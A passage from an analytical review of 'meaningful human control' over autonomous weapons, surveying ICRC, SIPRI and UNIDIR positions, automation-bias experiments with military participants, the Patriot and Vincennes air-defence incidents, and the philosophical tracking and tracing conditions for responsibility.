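N<sub>h</sub> is the number of people needed, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles, N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads on them, and the additional person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people. Sharing the work makes mistakes less likely, because one person cannot monitor the weapon, its targets and the surroundings at once. But dividing control among several people may also mean that none of them feels fully responsible for a death. Boulanin and colleagues want the division of roles to reinforce control, but do not explain how to achieve this.

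### The ICRC's position from 2016 to 2026

The ICRC had been working on the same problem for several years. *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), a paper for that April's CCW meeting, defined autonomous weapons by their critical functions. The ICRC chose a broad definition that includes some existing weapons because these could show which kinds of autonomy people already find acceptable, and why.

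The ICRC distinguished between control during development, control at activation and control while the weapon selects and attacks targets. It asked whether control in the first two stages could make up for having little or none in the third, but gave no general answer. A fixed rocket-defence system that performs one task for a short time in uncluttered surroundings might be predictable enough for this, while a mobile weapon that performs several tasks and searches a wide area for a long time might not be. The ICRC's list of possible components of control, which includes predictability, reliability and knowledge of the context, largely matches Article 36's four elements.

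Until May 2021, the ICRC left open whether limits on autonomous weapons should be binding law, national policy or shared practice. The ICRC (2021) then called for new law. It asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to regulate the rest.

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that machines may comply with IHL better than soldiers do. The ICRC replied that the right comparison is between people who attack targets they have chosen and people who attack targets they have not specifically chosen. The second group, it said, will find it harder to anticipate the effects. This is a good reply where a commander could use either an autonomous weapon or a non-autonomous one, but it is weaker for missile defence, where a crew that had to choose every target would often be too late.

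The ICRC developed its legal reasoning in the 2025 position paper. Users must assess every possible strike before activation because they cannot know which one will happen. Each strike must be lawful, whatever might trigger the weapon, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. Users must also allow for all changes they can reasonably foresee. They can do this only if there are few possibilities, so the ICRC wants strict limits.

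The ICRC sets a more demanding standard than Article 36, which claims that control decreases as area and time increase. If a commander can reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, the ICRC regards activating the weapon as an indiscriminate attack, regardless of how many such vehicles there are.

The ICRC also took a position on how many strikes one attack can include. In its view, each engagement of a person or object is a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated. A commander may therefore have to judge many attacks at one moment, but cannot use lawful strikes to excuse an unlawful one. The ICRC makes a limited allowance for related strikes. If several drones attack the radars of one air-defence system, the commander may consider what each strike contributes to disabling the whole system when judging proportionality. The combined attack must still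 have definite limits, so a commander could not group a week of unrelated strikes together.

Commanders also cannot excuse failing to take precautions by saying the weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. If they could feasibly have used a different weapon that allowed a person to prevent civilian harm, the law may have required them to use it.

The ICRC's recommended limits changed between 2021 and 2025, as this comparison shows:

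| Subject | 2021 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | Limits, such as allowing only military objectives by nature | Only military objectives by nature |
| Situations | Limits, such as use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects |
| Scale | Limits on the scale of use | Limits on scale, including the number of engagements |
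| Supervision | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | The ability to do these things as far as feasible, and otherwise a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism |

Most of the limits became stricter, but the supervision requirement became more flexible. Military objectives by nature, such as tanks, rarely change status between a weapon's activation and its strike. Under this rule, a Hornet that chose its own targets could attack a tank but not a civilian truck carrying soldiers. It could not attack even a tank if civilians or civilian objects were in the area.

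Governments had meanwhile been negotiating a draft text in the GGE. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) called the draft a strong and sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. The ICRC wanted governments to keep the requirement for human judgement and control, the detailed measures for implementing it, and the ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It objected that the draft did not ban weapons that target people, and that governments had removed the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature. It proposed wording for both, but did not make either a condition for starting negotiations.

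### Control over effects

In early September 2026, the ICRC's representative told the GGE that international humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon system. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the representative said that people must "control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack". In the ICRC's view, existing law already requires users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit their weapons' effects, so it did not regard this as a new rule.

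Direct control over a weapon is different from control over its effects. Once operators launch a missile they cannot recall, they have no direct control over it. They may still control its effects if they know what it reacts to, send it into waters that contain only warships, and know that it will sink when its fuel runs out. A stop button that leaves too little time to act gives operators some direct control over the weapon but little over its effects.

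The ICRC had earlier used broader language. Its *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) said that people must keep control "over weapon systems and the use of force", both to comply with international law and to satisfy ethical concerns. Its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) repeated the phrase. Someone who read only these papers and the 2026 statement could reasonably conclude that the ICRC had dropped half of its demand.

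Overall, the evidence suggests that the ICRC mostly clarified its view. In a statement to the GGE in March 2019, the ICRC (2019) described its concern only as the loss of human control over the use of force. A year later, Boulanin and colleagues specified that humans should control the use of the weapon in a specific attack and the consequences of that attack. By 2025 the ICRC accepted that supervision would sometimes not be feasible. The word "direct" also matters, because a commander who decides where a weapon may search and when it must shut down controls it indirectly, and the ICRC never suggested that indirect control was unnecessary. Its statement concerned only what IHL requires, so it did not withdraw the ethical argument either.

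The clarification still changes what a government would have to show to object to a weapon. Under the 2018 wording, it could object to any weapon that nobody can stop after launch, but the 2026 wording would require it to show that the users could not anticipate or limit what the weapon would do. To prevent governments from using this flexibility to avoid the safeguards, the ICRC insisted that all the measures in the draft were a minimum requirement for every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied. Some governments wanted to choose among the measures. The draft also set no maximum area or duration, as the ICRC pointed out, so a commander would still have to decide how large an area is too large.

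### What SIPRI asks on its own account

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) examined the law more closely in a SIPRI report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, which is more neutral than the ICRC's later position paper. They avoided the phrase "human control" because governments disagreed about its meaning, and wrote instead about the "type and degree of human–machine interaction" that IHL requires.

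SIPRI found that complying with IHL requires people to be able to do three things: foresee whether a weapon's effects would be unlawful, operate it in a way that limits its effects as the law demands, and afterwards trace what it did back to the people responsible. The ICRC's idea of control over effects includes foreseeing and limiting, but not tracing. Tracing helps courts and investigators more than it helps a commander during an attack.

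Beyond these conditions, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac concluded that IHL gives no general answer about how people and machines must share the work. They set out questions for governments under four headings:

- **Who:** Does responsibility for using the weapon lie with one person or several, and if several, how do their contributions fit together?
- **What:** May a machine make some or all of the value judgements that the law requires?
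- **When:** How long before a strike may someone make the legal assessment?
- **Where:** How far from the place of the strike may the assessment be made?

The answers could determine, for example, whether a Hornet's launch crew may rely on the engineers who wrote its target profile. The 2020 report was more definite, stating that decisions at earlier stages cannot replace measures at the point of use that let users judge the specific attack.

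Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac traced much of the disagreement to two readings of IHL. On one reading, IHL regulates only effects, so armed forces may combine people and machines however they like if the anticipated or actual effects are lawful. On the other, it also requires people to make certain evaluations and judgements themselves.

The ICRC uses the phrase "control over effects", but it also requires a person, not the machine, to judge each attack in its particular circumstances. Suppose a drone had tested so well that a commander could expect its strikes to be lawful anywhere in a country. If only effects mattered, the commander could release it without studying the area. The ICRC would still object, because no person would have judged each attack. Better technology would therefore not settle the dispute over whether only effects matter. SIPRI's researchers asked governments to say openly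 whether they want human involvement only to prevent unlawful effects, or also to preserve human agency and responsibility.

### Is this control or weapons regulation?

One objection to many of the ICRC's and SIPRI's proposals is that they regulate a weapon without obviously giving anyone control over it, as when a treaty limits the weapon to attacking tanks in empty deserts. Similarly, a fence around a minefield keeps people away, but each mine still explodes when something sets it off.

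Boulanin and colleagues define the "elements of human control" as the measures needed to make a weapon's use lawful, ethically acceptable and militarily useful. They say these measures can include any necessary constraint on an autonomous weapon. This is a weak answer by itself because it makes restrictions a form of control by definition.

For Boulanin and colleagues, the aim is to control the consequences of an attack, not every action of the machine, so deciding where, when and against what a weapon may operate is a way of exercising control. They add that limits on the weapon's parameters can support a person's judgement but cannot replace it. Measures that control the environment do not release users from their duty to make the judgements that IHL requires either.

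This suggests that a restriction contributes to human control if it helps the user foresee or limit the effects of a particular attack. If a manufacturer secretly programs a drone to shut down after ten minutes, the limit may well save civilians, but it does not help a commander who does not know about it. A commander who knows about the limit, or sets it, can take it into account when judging who might be on the road.

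By this test, restricting weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature can count as human control, because it makes the status of the eventual target easier to foresee. The ICRC evidently agrees, since in its August 2026 paper it proposed adding that restriction to the draft's list of measures for human judgement and control. It put the ban on weapons that target people in a separate paragraph. The case for that ban is also partly about foresight, because a user cannot know at activation who will be wounded or trying to surrender when the weapon strikes. But the ICRC also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire such weapons, which is a reason to regulate them however well a commander could control them in battle.

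## What does UNIDIR ask of the operator, and can operators do it?

By 2025 the ICRC wanted people to supervise autonomous weapons only as far as was feasible. Feasibility depends on the weapon and on what a person at a screen can notice, understand and do in the time available. UNIDIR discussed some of these human limits in its 2014 paper, and one of its researchers examined them in detail in 2022.

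### A phrase for organising the discussion

In 2014, UNIDIR treated "meaningful human control" as a way to organise a discussion that people could follow without technical knowledge. It did not try to define the phrase, and it left the legal, moral and technical questions open. It pointed out that "meaningful" is subjective and might refer to whether someone has enough time to intervene, exercise judgement or stop an attack. "Control" is no clearer, since people disagree about how much control good design can provide.

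UNIDIR pointed out, as Docherty later did, that law already works with undefined terms, and it doubted that governments needed a precise definition. But governments that wanted to turn the phrase into a rule would have to answer harder questions, including what would assure them that people were really exercising control and whether the rule would cast doubt on weapons already in use. They would also have to work out how people could keep control if the enemy jammed their communications, or if both sides had machines that fought faster than anyone could follow.

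The paper went through eight matters that affect control:

- what the weapon does;
- the area in which it operates;
- the time for which it operates;
- how predictable it is;
- whether it attacks objects or people;
- whether it stays in one place or moves around;
- how reliably it must comply with the law;
- how anyone could verify that a state was following the rules.

UNIDIR put the weapon's function first because it thought control depends above all on whether the operator and the commander both understand what the weapon does and what else is in the target area. It had doubts about most of the other items. A time limit might achieve little if the crew reactivates the weapon whenever the limit expires. A weapon may do exactly what its programmer expects and still surprise the commander. Since no machine works perfectly, governments would have to decide whether to accept a weapon that they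 know will sometimes break rules that soldiers must always obey.

UNIDIR also wondered why the Phalanx and Iron Dome had caused so little concern, and suggested finding out how much control people really have over them.

### What the interface must show

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) covers the screens, buttons and other controls that connect an operator to a weapon. Puscas works at UNIDIR, but the institute does not necessarily share the report's views. An interface should let the operator observe the weapon's status, understand how it will behave, and influence what it does.

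It should also help the operator understand the surroundings. Specialists call this situation awareness and divide it into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A Hornet operator might see a truck, realise that it is carrying shells to the front, and anticipate that a bus will be beside it when the drone arrives. A correct on-screen label for the truck would not help the operator anticipate the bus.

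The US directive requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with traceable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Puscas worried that designers would read this as a demand for simplicity. Many specialists think a simple display of a complicated weapon hides the complexity without reducing it.

More information is not always better either. Suppose a screen shows an 87% probability that an object is a legitimate target. Puscas asked whether 87% is enough to attack, and what the other 13% means. An operator with a few seconds to decide has no good way to answer. Explanations of an AI system's reasoning can also overload people in combat, or lead them to accept a conclusion they should have checked.

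Designers do better when they start from the operator's work. In studies of reconnaissance drones, operators wanted to "fly the camera" and point it where the mission required, so designers did not make them control the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw.

### What training must supply

Operators need to know which tasks the machine performs, what its limits are and what it tends to get wrong. One expert told Puscas that engineers like to show where a system works best and find it harder to be open about its weaknesses. Research on partly automated cars shows that crashes can happen when drivers believe the car is handling more of the driving than it is.

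Weapons that keep learning during use are harder to train for. The system may learn differently in battle than it did during training, so the crew's understanding of it may be out of date. Puscas thought such crews would need retraining at suitable intervals.

Control during use depends on both the interface and the training, because operators need a display that reveals mistakes and must know when to doubt it. Puscas cites John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, who holds that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Hawley (2017) led the Army's internal efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant after their missiles shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

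Even good training has limits, because people cannot pay close attention for long when nothing happens. After the Patriot incidents, Major General Michael Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic", according to Breaking Defense. Greater reliability makes this worse, because the less often a machine fails, the less likely its supervisor is to be ready when it does. Specialists call this the automation conundrum. Puscas's favoured remedy was to give operators real work, such as searching for particular objects, so that they stay mentally involved.

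### Five things an operator needs

Puscas's work adds knowledge of the system to the awareness, time and means of intervening that the ICRC had already asked for in 2019. An operator who sees a mistake must also be free to act on it, so a fuller list would be:

- knowledge of the system, including its known faults;
- awareness of the situation around the target;
- time to think before the weapon strikes;
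- a means to intervene that works when the operator needs it;
- authority to refuse what the machine proposes, without punishment for using it.

The ICRC warned that supervision is "not a panacea" even if its three conditions are met. One reason it gave was automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than it deserves. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

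### Do people follow bad advice?

Recent experiments with military participants are fairly reassuring. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then made a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 experiment in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries.

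In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

Kahn and colleagues think training probably explains the difference, but they cannot prove it because West Point also selects its students, and the cadets were better at the task from the start. The cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, compared with 52% for the public, which is little better than guessing. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but other differences between the groups may remain.

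They also reported that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of the easier rounds with an AI adviser, about the same as the public. The figure probably overstates the cadets' distrust. The advice was correct in only about half of those rounds, so 44% would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, the figure includes rounds in which they had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

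A larger study, "Black Box Warfare", tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, participants were averse to the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but less so when the advice was explained. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, done with two colleagues. Participants were more willing to approve a strike if the information came from human intelligence officers than if it came from an AI system, but more detailed information removed this difference. Shereshevsky found no automation bias but cautioned against relying on a single study.

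These results count against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But someone can be reluctant to approve an AI system's targets and still fail to notice which ones are wrong. An explanation that makes people approve more strikes improves their control only if it helps them tell good recommendations from bad ones.

Civilian participants did much worse in the two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman et al., 2024). In each of twelve rounds, they saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they then decided whether to fire a simulated missile.

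In a laboratory experiment with 135 participants, people reversed 58.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In an online experiment with 423 participants, people reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed. The participants never found out whether they had been right, so they could not learn that the robot was guessing. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military targeting.

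The studies' results may differ because of what people could check. Holbrook's participants could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory, and the less confident they were, the more readily they deferred to it. The cadets had practised and could compare the aircraft with a guide. This fits Puscas's argument that operators need independent knowledge and a display that lets them use it.

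None of this shows how well people supervise a weapon that acts by itself. Kahn and colleagues tested whether people accepted wrong advice, not whether they noticed a danger that the machine had missed. Their survey took a median of twelve minutes, which is too short to reproduce the experience of working for months with a machine that is nearly always right. They cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so a short experiment with an unreliable adviser may make people look more careful than they would be at work.

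### What happened with air defence

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied how much control people have over air defences. They catalogued the automated features of 28 systems and examined four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft.

One was the Patriot, an American missile system with semi-automatic and automatic modes. In automatic mode, once an operator has declared the system ready, it can fire without further human action, and the crew has a few seconds to veto the shot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. The system fired eleven times in that campaign, so these two mistakes made up 18% of its engagements.

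The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Its classification criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, though they could have been limited to those Iraq was known to have. The system for identifying friendly aircraft also failed to get a response from the Tornado. The British Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Puscas cites an account that gives Patriot operators only ten seconds to use their veto. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision.

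The Army knew the classification software was unreliable, but it had kept promising a technical fix and had not made the problem clear to the operators. It had also reduced the crews' training because it was so confident in automatic mode. According to Bode and Watts, the crew lacked the information, expertise and time to overrule the machine.

Bode and Watts concluded that an operator needs to understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choices. The operator should also be able to stop an attack. They call human–machine interaction the "decisive element" of control, more important than limits on the weapon or its surroundings.

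The Patriot case supports their conditions better than it supports that ranking. An alert crew would still have seen a missile on the screen. Narrower classification criteria might have prevented the Tornado's loss even if the crew had acted the same way. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on software development, arguing that decisions by procurement officials and contractors set operators up to fail.

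Ding applies the same argument to the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Writers disagree about whether its crew trusted their Aegis combat system too much or too little. Puscas blames a confusing display and overconfidence in the technology. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew rejected the identification, and Bode and Watts also see the incident as a case of too little trust. Telling operators to be more sceptical of the system would make sense on Puscas's account, but on the others it might have made things worse.

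### Has practice lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts argue that as engineers automated more air defence functions, operators went from controlling the weapons to watching them. They say armed forces accepted each change, and that together the changes created an unspoken norm that human control is sufficient even when the operator has little ability to judge the target. Governments could then promise meaningful human control in a treaty and mean only this weaker form.

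Their best evidence is an American law from 1987 that allows ballistic missile defences to use lethal force only by "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody defined the phrase. Hawley, whom they cite, thought it required little more in practice than having someone at the control station.

This is good evidence that the standard for air defence has fallen, but weaker evidence that governments would accept so little control elsewhere. Bode and Watts chose incidents in which something had gone badly wrong, which can show how supervision fails but not how often. They infer the norm largely from the fact that armed forces kept automating after these failures.

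After the 2003 incidents, the United States required Patriot crews to obtain specific authorisation from the Air Force before firing. Hawley thought this took the Patriot "out of the fight", because an incoming ballistic missile left too little time to ask. More human control made the weapon less useful for its main task, which helps explain why armed forces accept less control in air defence. It does not justify accepting as little control over a drone that searches a road for trucks, where waiting may only mean missing a target.

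### Who can refuse?

An operator may have the right to reject a target but still have good reasons not to do so. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes how a commander who follows personal judgement and turns out to be wrong may seem reckless, while one who followed the AI system can say it was the best tool available.

Organisations can change this. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the US Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and found that organisations can use the same technologies in very different ways. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argued that commanders' attitudes determine whether staff see judgement as a duty or as a source of delay. It also argued that authority alone is not enough if the software removes the alternatives and presents a single "best" target, because the commander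 may not know there were other options.

The number of targets also matters. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds a hundred legitimate targets a year and an AI system that produces fifty a day. With the AI system, a commander who could have examined each of the hundred closely would have to spend far less time on each target or leave many of them alone.

### Which definitions depend on the operator?

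Knowledge of the system is the most achievable of the five requirements because people can acquire it before anyone activates the system, as long as the makers disclose its faults and the software does not change unexpectedly. The Patriot crews lacked this knowledge because of decisions about training and communication, not because people cannot learn it. Armed forces can also authorize operators to refuse, and can protect those who do. Engineers can provide a means to intervene, though an enemy may jam it.

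Awareness and time are harder to guarantee. An operator who moves a Hornet's camera along a road and chooses among vehicles has a reasonable chance of understanding the target. An operator who only watches the drone for mistakes has just seconds to notice and stop one, possibly after a long and uneventful flight. A crew supervising a Phalanx cannot deliberate about each incoming missile.

These limits do not greatly affect Article 36's definition or the ICRC's position since 2025, because both rely mainly on an informed judgement at activation. Boulanin and colleagues rely more on supervision. They would want a supervisor in a place like a busy road, but a supervisor can easily miss something there.

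A treaty that made everything on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' list compulsory would depend heavily on the operator, because the list includes time to deliberate and the ability to intervene. The approach of Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) also depends heavily on the operator, since they want the human to act as a fail-safe as well as a moral agent who can be held accountable. A human fail-safe has to act when the machine fails, which is when a bored supervisor is least likely to be ready.

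Bode and Watts's definition depends most on the operator, but they would not regard this as a flaw. They want international law to treat their three conditions as limits on which weapons states may develop. If no crew could meet the conditions with a particular weapon, they would consider it unacceptable. A government that wants to keep the Phalanx therefore has to either reject their standard for fast defensive weapons or argue that the crew exercises enough judgement in deciding to switch the gun on.

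## What do philosophers mean by tracking and tracing?

Bode and Watts judge control by what a crew can know and do at the console. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, wanted an account that also covered people who never touch the weapon, such as engineers, commanders and lawmakers.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to prevent responsibility gaps, which are harms for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Suppose a drone mistakes a bus for an army truck. The operator trusted the label on the screen, the commander trusted the test reports, and the engineers never expected anyone to use the drone where there were buses. A court could punish one of them anyway. The two philosophers thought such verdicts would be unfair and hard to enforce, because criminal responsibility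 usually depends on what people knew and intended, and on whether they had the capacity and opportunity to act.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with drone swarms in emergencies, summarises four kinds of gap that Santoni de Sio later distinguished with Giulio Mecacci. There may be nobody to blame for a harm, nobody who can explain it as a moral matter, nobody who can explain it to the public, or nobody in a position to prevent it. The last kind of gap exists before any harm occurs, so finding someone to blame afterwards cannot close it.

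Some philosophers think the concept of a responsibility gap is a mistake. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that the harm such machines cause is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others behind the machine. They see the real problem as whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the concept incoherent and prefer the term "control gaps", in which an agent's causal control differs from the moral control it should have. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

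An account of control would still be useful if these critics were right. Veluwenkamp (2022) pointed out in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that somebody has to make sure the right person has enough control over a machine, whether or not responsibility gaps exist.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted a theory of everyday moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. This requires the process that leads them to act, called a mechanism, to respond to reasons and to be their own.

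Someone with severe agoraphobia may know that they ought to go outside to help a stranger and still be unable to. They lack guidance control because their decision-making mechanism does not respond to a strong reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. To own a mechanism, people must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to them as a result. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision.

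The theory does not require a person to be close to the result of an action, which made it useful for thinking about weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act. They could then ask whether that mechanism, including both the people and the weapon, responds to reasons (tracking) and whether it belongs to anyone (tracing).

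### The tracking condition

The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a belief counts as knowledge only if it follows the truth. For example, a television viewer might see Roger Federer win match point at Wimbledon and conclude that he is this year's champion. But rain has stopped play, and the channel is showing last year's final. If Federer goes on to win this year's final too, the viewer's belief is true, but the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost, so it isn't knowledge.

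Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track both facts and reasons:

- Had the relevant facts been different, the system would have registered the difference and behaved accordingly.
- Had the relevant human moral reasons been different, the system would have behaved accordingly.

In their example, a system that tracks the facts would detect any children at a target, and would not report children if there were none. If the people there turned out to be young men carrying explosives, a commander might have a reason to attack after all, and a system that tracks reasons would allow for the change of plan.

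A good record is therefore not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. They also repeat a story that a British naval system in the Falklands War supposedly classified an incoming Argentine Exocet as friendly because allies used the same missile. A commander wants to shoot down enemy missiles, and a missile's type is only a rough guide to which side fired it.

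The system must respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", which requires evidence. Watching the weapon in action provides little, because it doesn't show what the weapon would have done if a different vehicle had appeared. Testers have to vary the circumstances deliberately. Machine-learning systems can meet this requirement in principle, even though they rely on probabilities.

The condition requires the system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. A weapon that does not respond to its operator's wishes in some situations might still track the reasons of its designers or of the lawmakers who set its limits.

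### The tracing condition

Drunk drivers may be too impaired to make decisions when they crash, but we hold them responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. Philosophers say the responsibility *traces* back to the earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases with several people and a machine. In their example, a pilot relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot should check beforehand that the system will allow them to do what they ought to do in an emergency, and the engineers should make that check possible. If the engineers did not, responsibility for an accident may trace back to them.

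Tracing requires at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system who meets both of these requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

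Tracing requires the same person to have both the technical knowledge and the sense of duty. It is not enough for an engineer to have the first and a commander the second.

### One drone on a supply road

Suppose a drone like the Hornet chooses its own targets. Its commander wants to stop ammunition from reaching the front and to spare civilians. In tests in many kinds of light and weather, the drone ignored buses and farm lorries. If a bus had come down the road today, the drone would have flown on, and if the commander had heard of a truce, a signal would have recalled it, so the tracking condition holds. The tracing condition also holds, because the commander has trained with the drone, knows its faults and expects to answer for whatever it hits.

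Now suppose that the army trucks in the training pictures were all muddy, and the software has in effect learned to detect mud. For a week only army trucks use the road, and the drone makes no mistakes. It would still have struck a muddy school bus, so tracking fails. Tracing may still hold if an engineer has discovered the fault and realises that people would rightly blame them for its results.

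Tracking can also fail even when the drone recognises vehicles perfectly. If the enemy jams its communications link and the designers did not program it to return when it loses contact, the drone will strike even after a truce has removed the commander's reason to attack.

Tracing fails when nobody both understands the drone's limits and feels answerable for them. Suppose the engineers know that the drone confuses buses with trucks in fog but think the commander should decide when to use it. The commander accepts responsibility for every strike but believes that the drone works in fog. Tracing fails here even on a clear day, when the drone may track well and harm no civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case of this kind and regard it as a responsibility gap. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in a similar position, because the Army had not properly warned them about their software.

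Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that both conditions hold even when a commander knows that the drone cannot tell buses from trucks and sends it anyway to gain a military advantage. The drone responds to the commander's reasons, although they are bad, and the commander knows what it will do. The attack would be unlawful, and the commander would be culpable because they were in control. So a weapon can be under meaningful human control, in this sense, while its user breaks the law. By contrast, when the ICRC speaks of controlling effects, it expects users to limit those effects as IHL requires.

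### What design and institutions can contribute

"System" has a broad meaning in this account. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) counts drivers, roads and traffic laws as parts of the driving system for partly automated cars. For the drone on the supply road, the system would include the operator, the planning staff and the rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force. If there is a truce, an officer can recall the drone even though the drone cannot understand what a truce is. This answers the objection that machines are not intelligent enough to recognise moral reasons, because people elsewhere in the system can recognise them or engineers can allow for them in the design.

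Designers can also change the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The military equivalents are the fences and exclusion zones that Boulanin and colleagues list among their control measures. These can count as control under the tracking condition because they remove situations in which the weapon would respond wrongly.

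If people can exercise so much control through design and planning, they may not have to be involved at engagement. The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Mark Roorda replied that existing NATO targeting procedures, if commanders follow them properly, keep the weapon under sufficient control without an operator at that stage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that people can control an outcome from a distance in space and time, and that a person's official duties help determine what they are responsible for.

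They doubted, however, that existing procedures were good enough. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, had listed what a general would need to consider before releasing an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether the staff could deactivate it immediately, and how well its operators were trained. But a general can be ordered to consider all this without being able to do it. Commanders who depend on computers may also feel less responsible for the results. Because training affects both understanding and the sense of responsibility, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard it as part of designing the system.

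In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) criticises a 2022 framework for autonomous weapons on similar grounds. The framework includes only the operator, although many other people can influence a weapon from further away. In the tracking and tracing account, an attentive operator is one possible source of control, and a force that could not rely on its operators might compensate through other sources.

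### Near and distant reasons

People involved in the same attack have many reasons, which may conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. A driver's intention to brake is a near, or "proximal", reason. The plan to get home safely is more distant, and traffic law and society's values are more distant still. Distant reasons tend to come earlier and to be more complex. On the supply road, the operator's intention to hit a particular truck would be proximal, the commander's plan to close the road would be more distant, and the law on protecting civilians would be more distant still.

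The order matters because a system may respond to near reasons but not distant ones. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot drove into a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. The car would have stopped if he had braked, so it responded to his near reasons. It did not respond to his plan to arrive safely, because it did not detect the lorry or recognise that he was not ready to take over. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concluded that better automation can sometimes give people more control than extra human intervention would.

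They offered a simple illustrative rule. The system responds to a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one, and it follows the nearest of the reasons that remain. In one of their examples, a driver tries to pass the scene of an accident, but his car does not respond to the accelerator, pulls over and tells him to help. The law, a more distant reason, requires him to stop, so the car does not act on his wish to go home.

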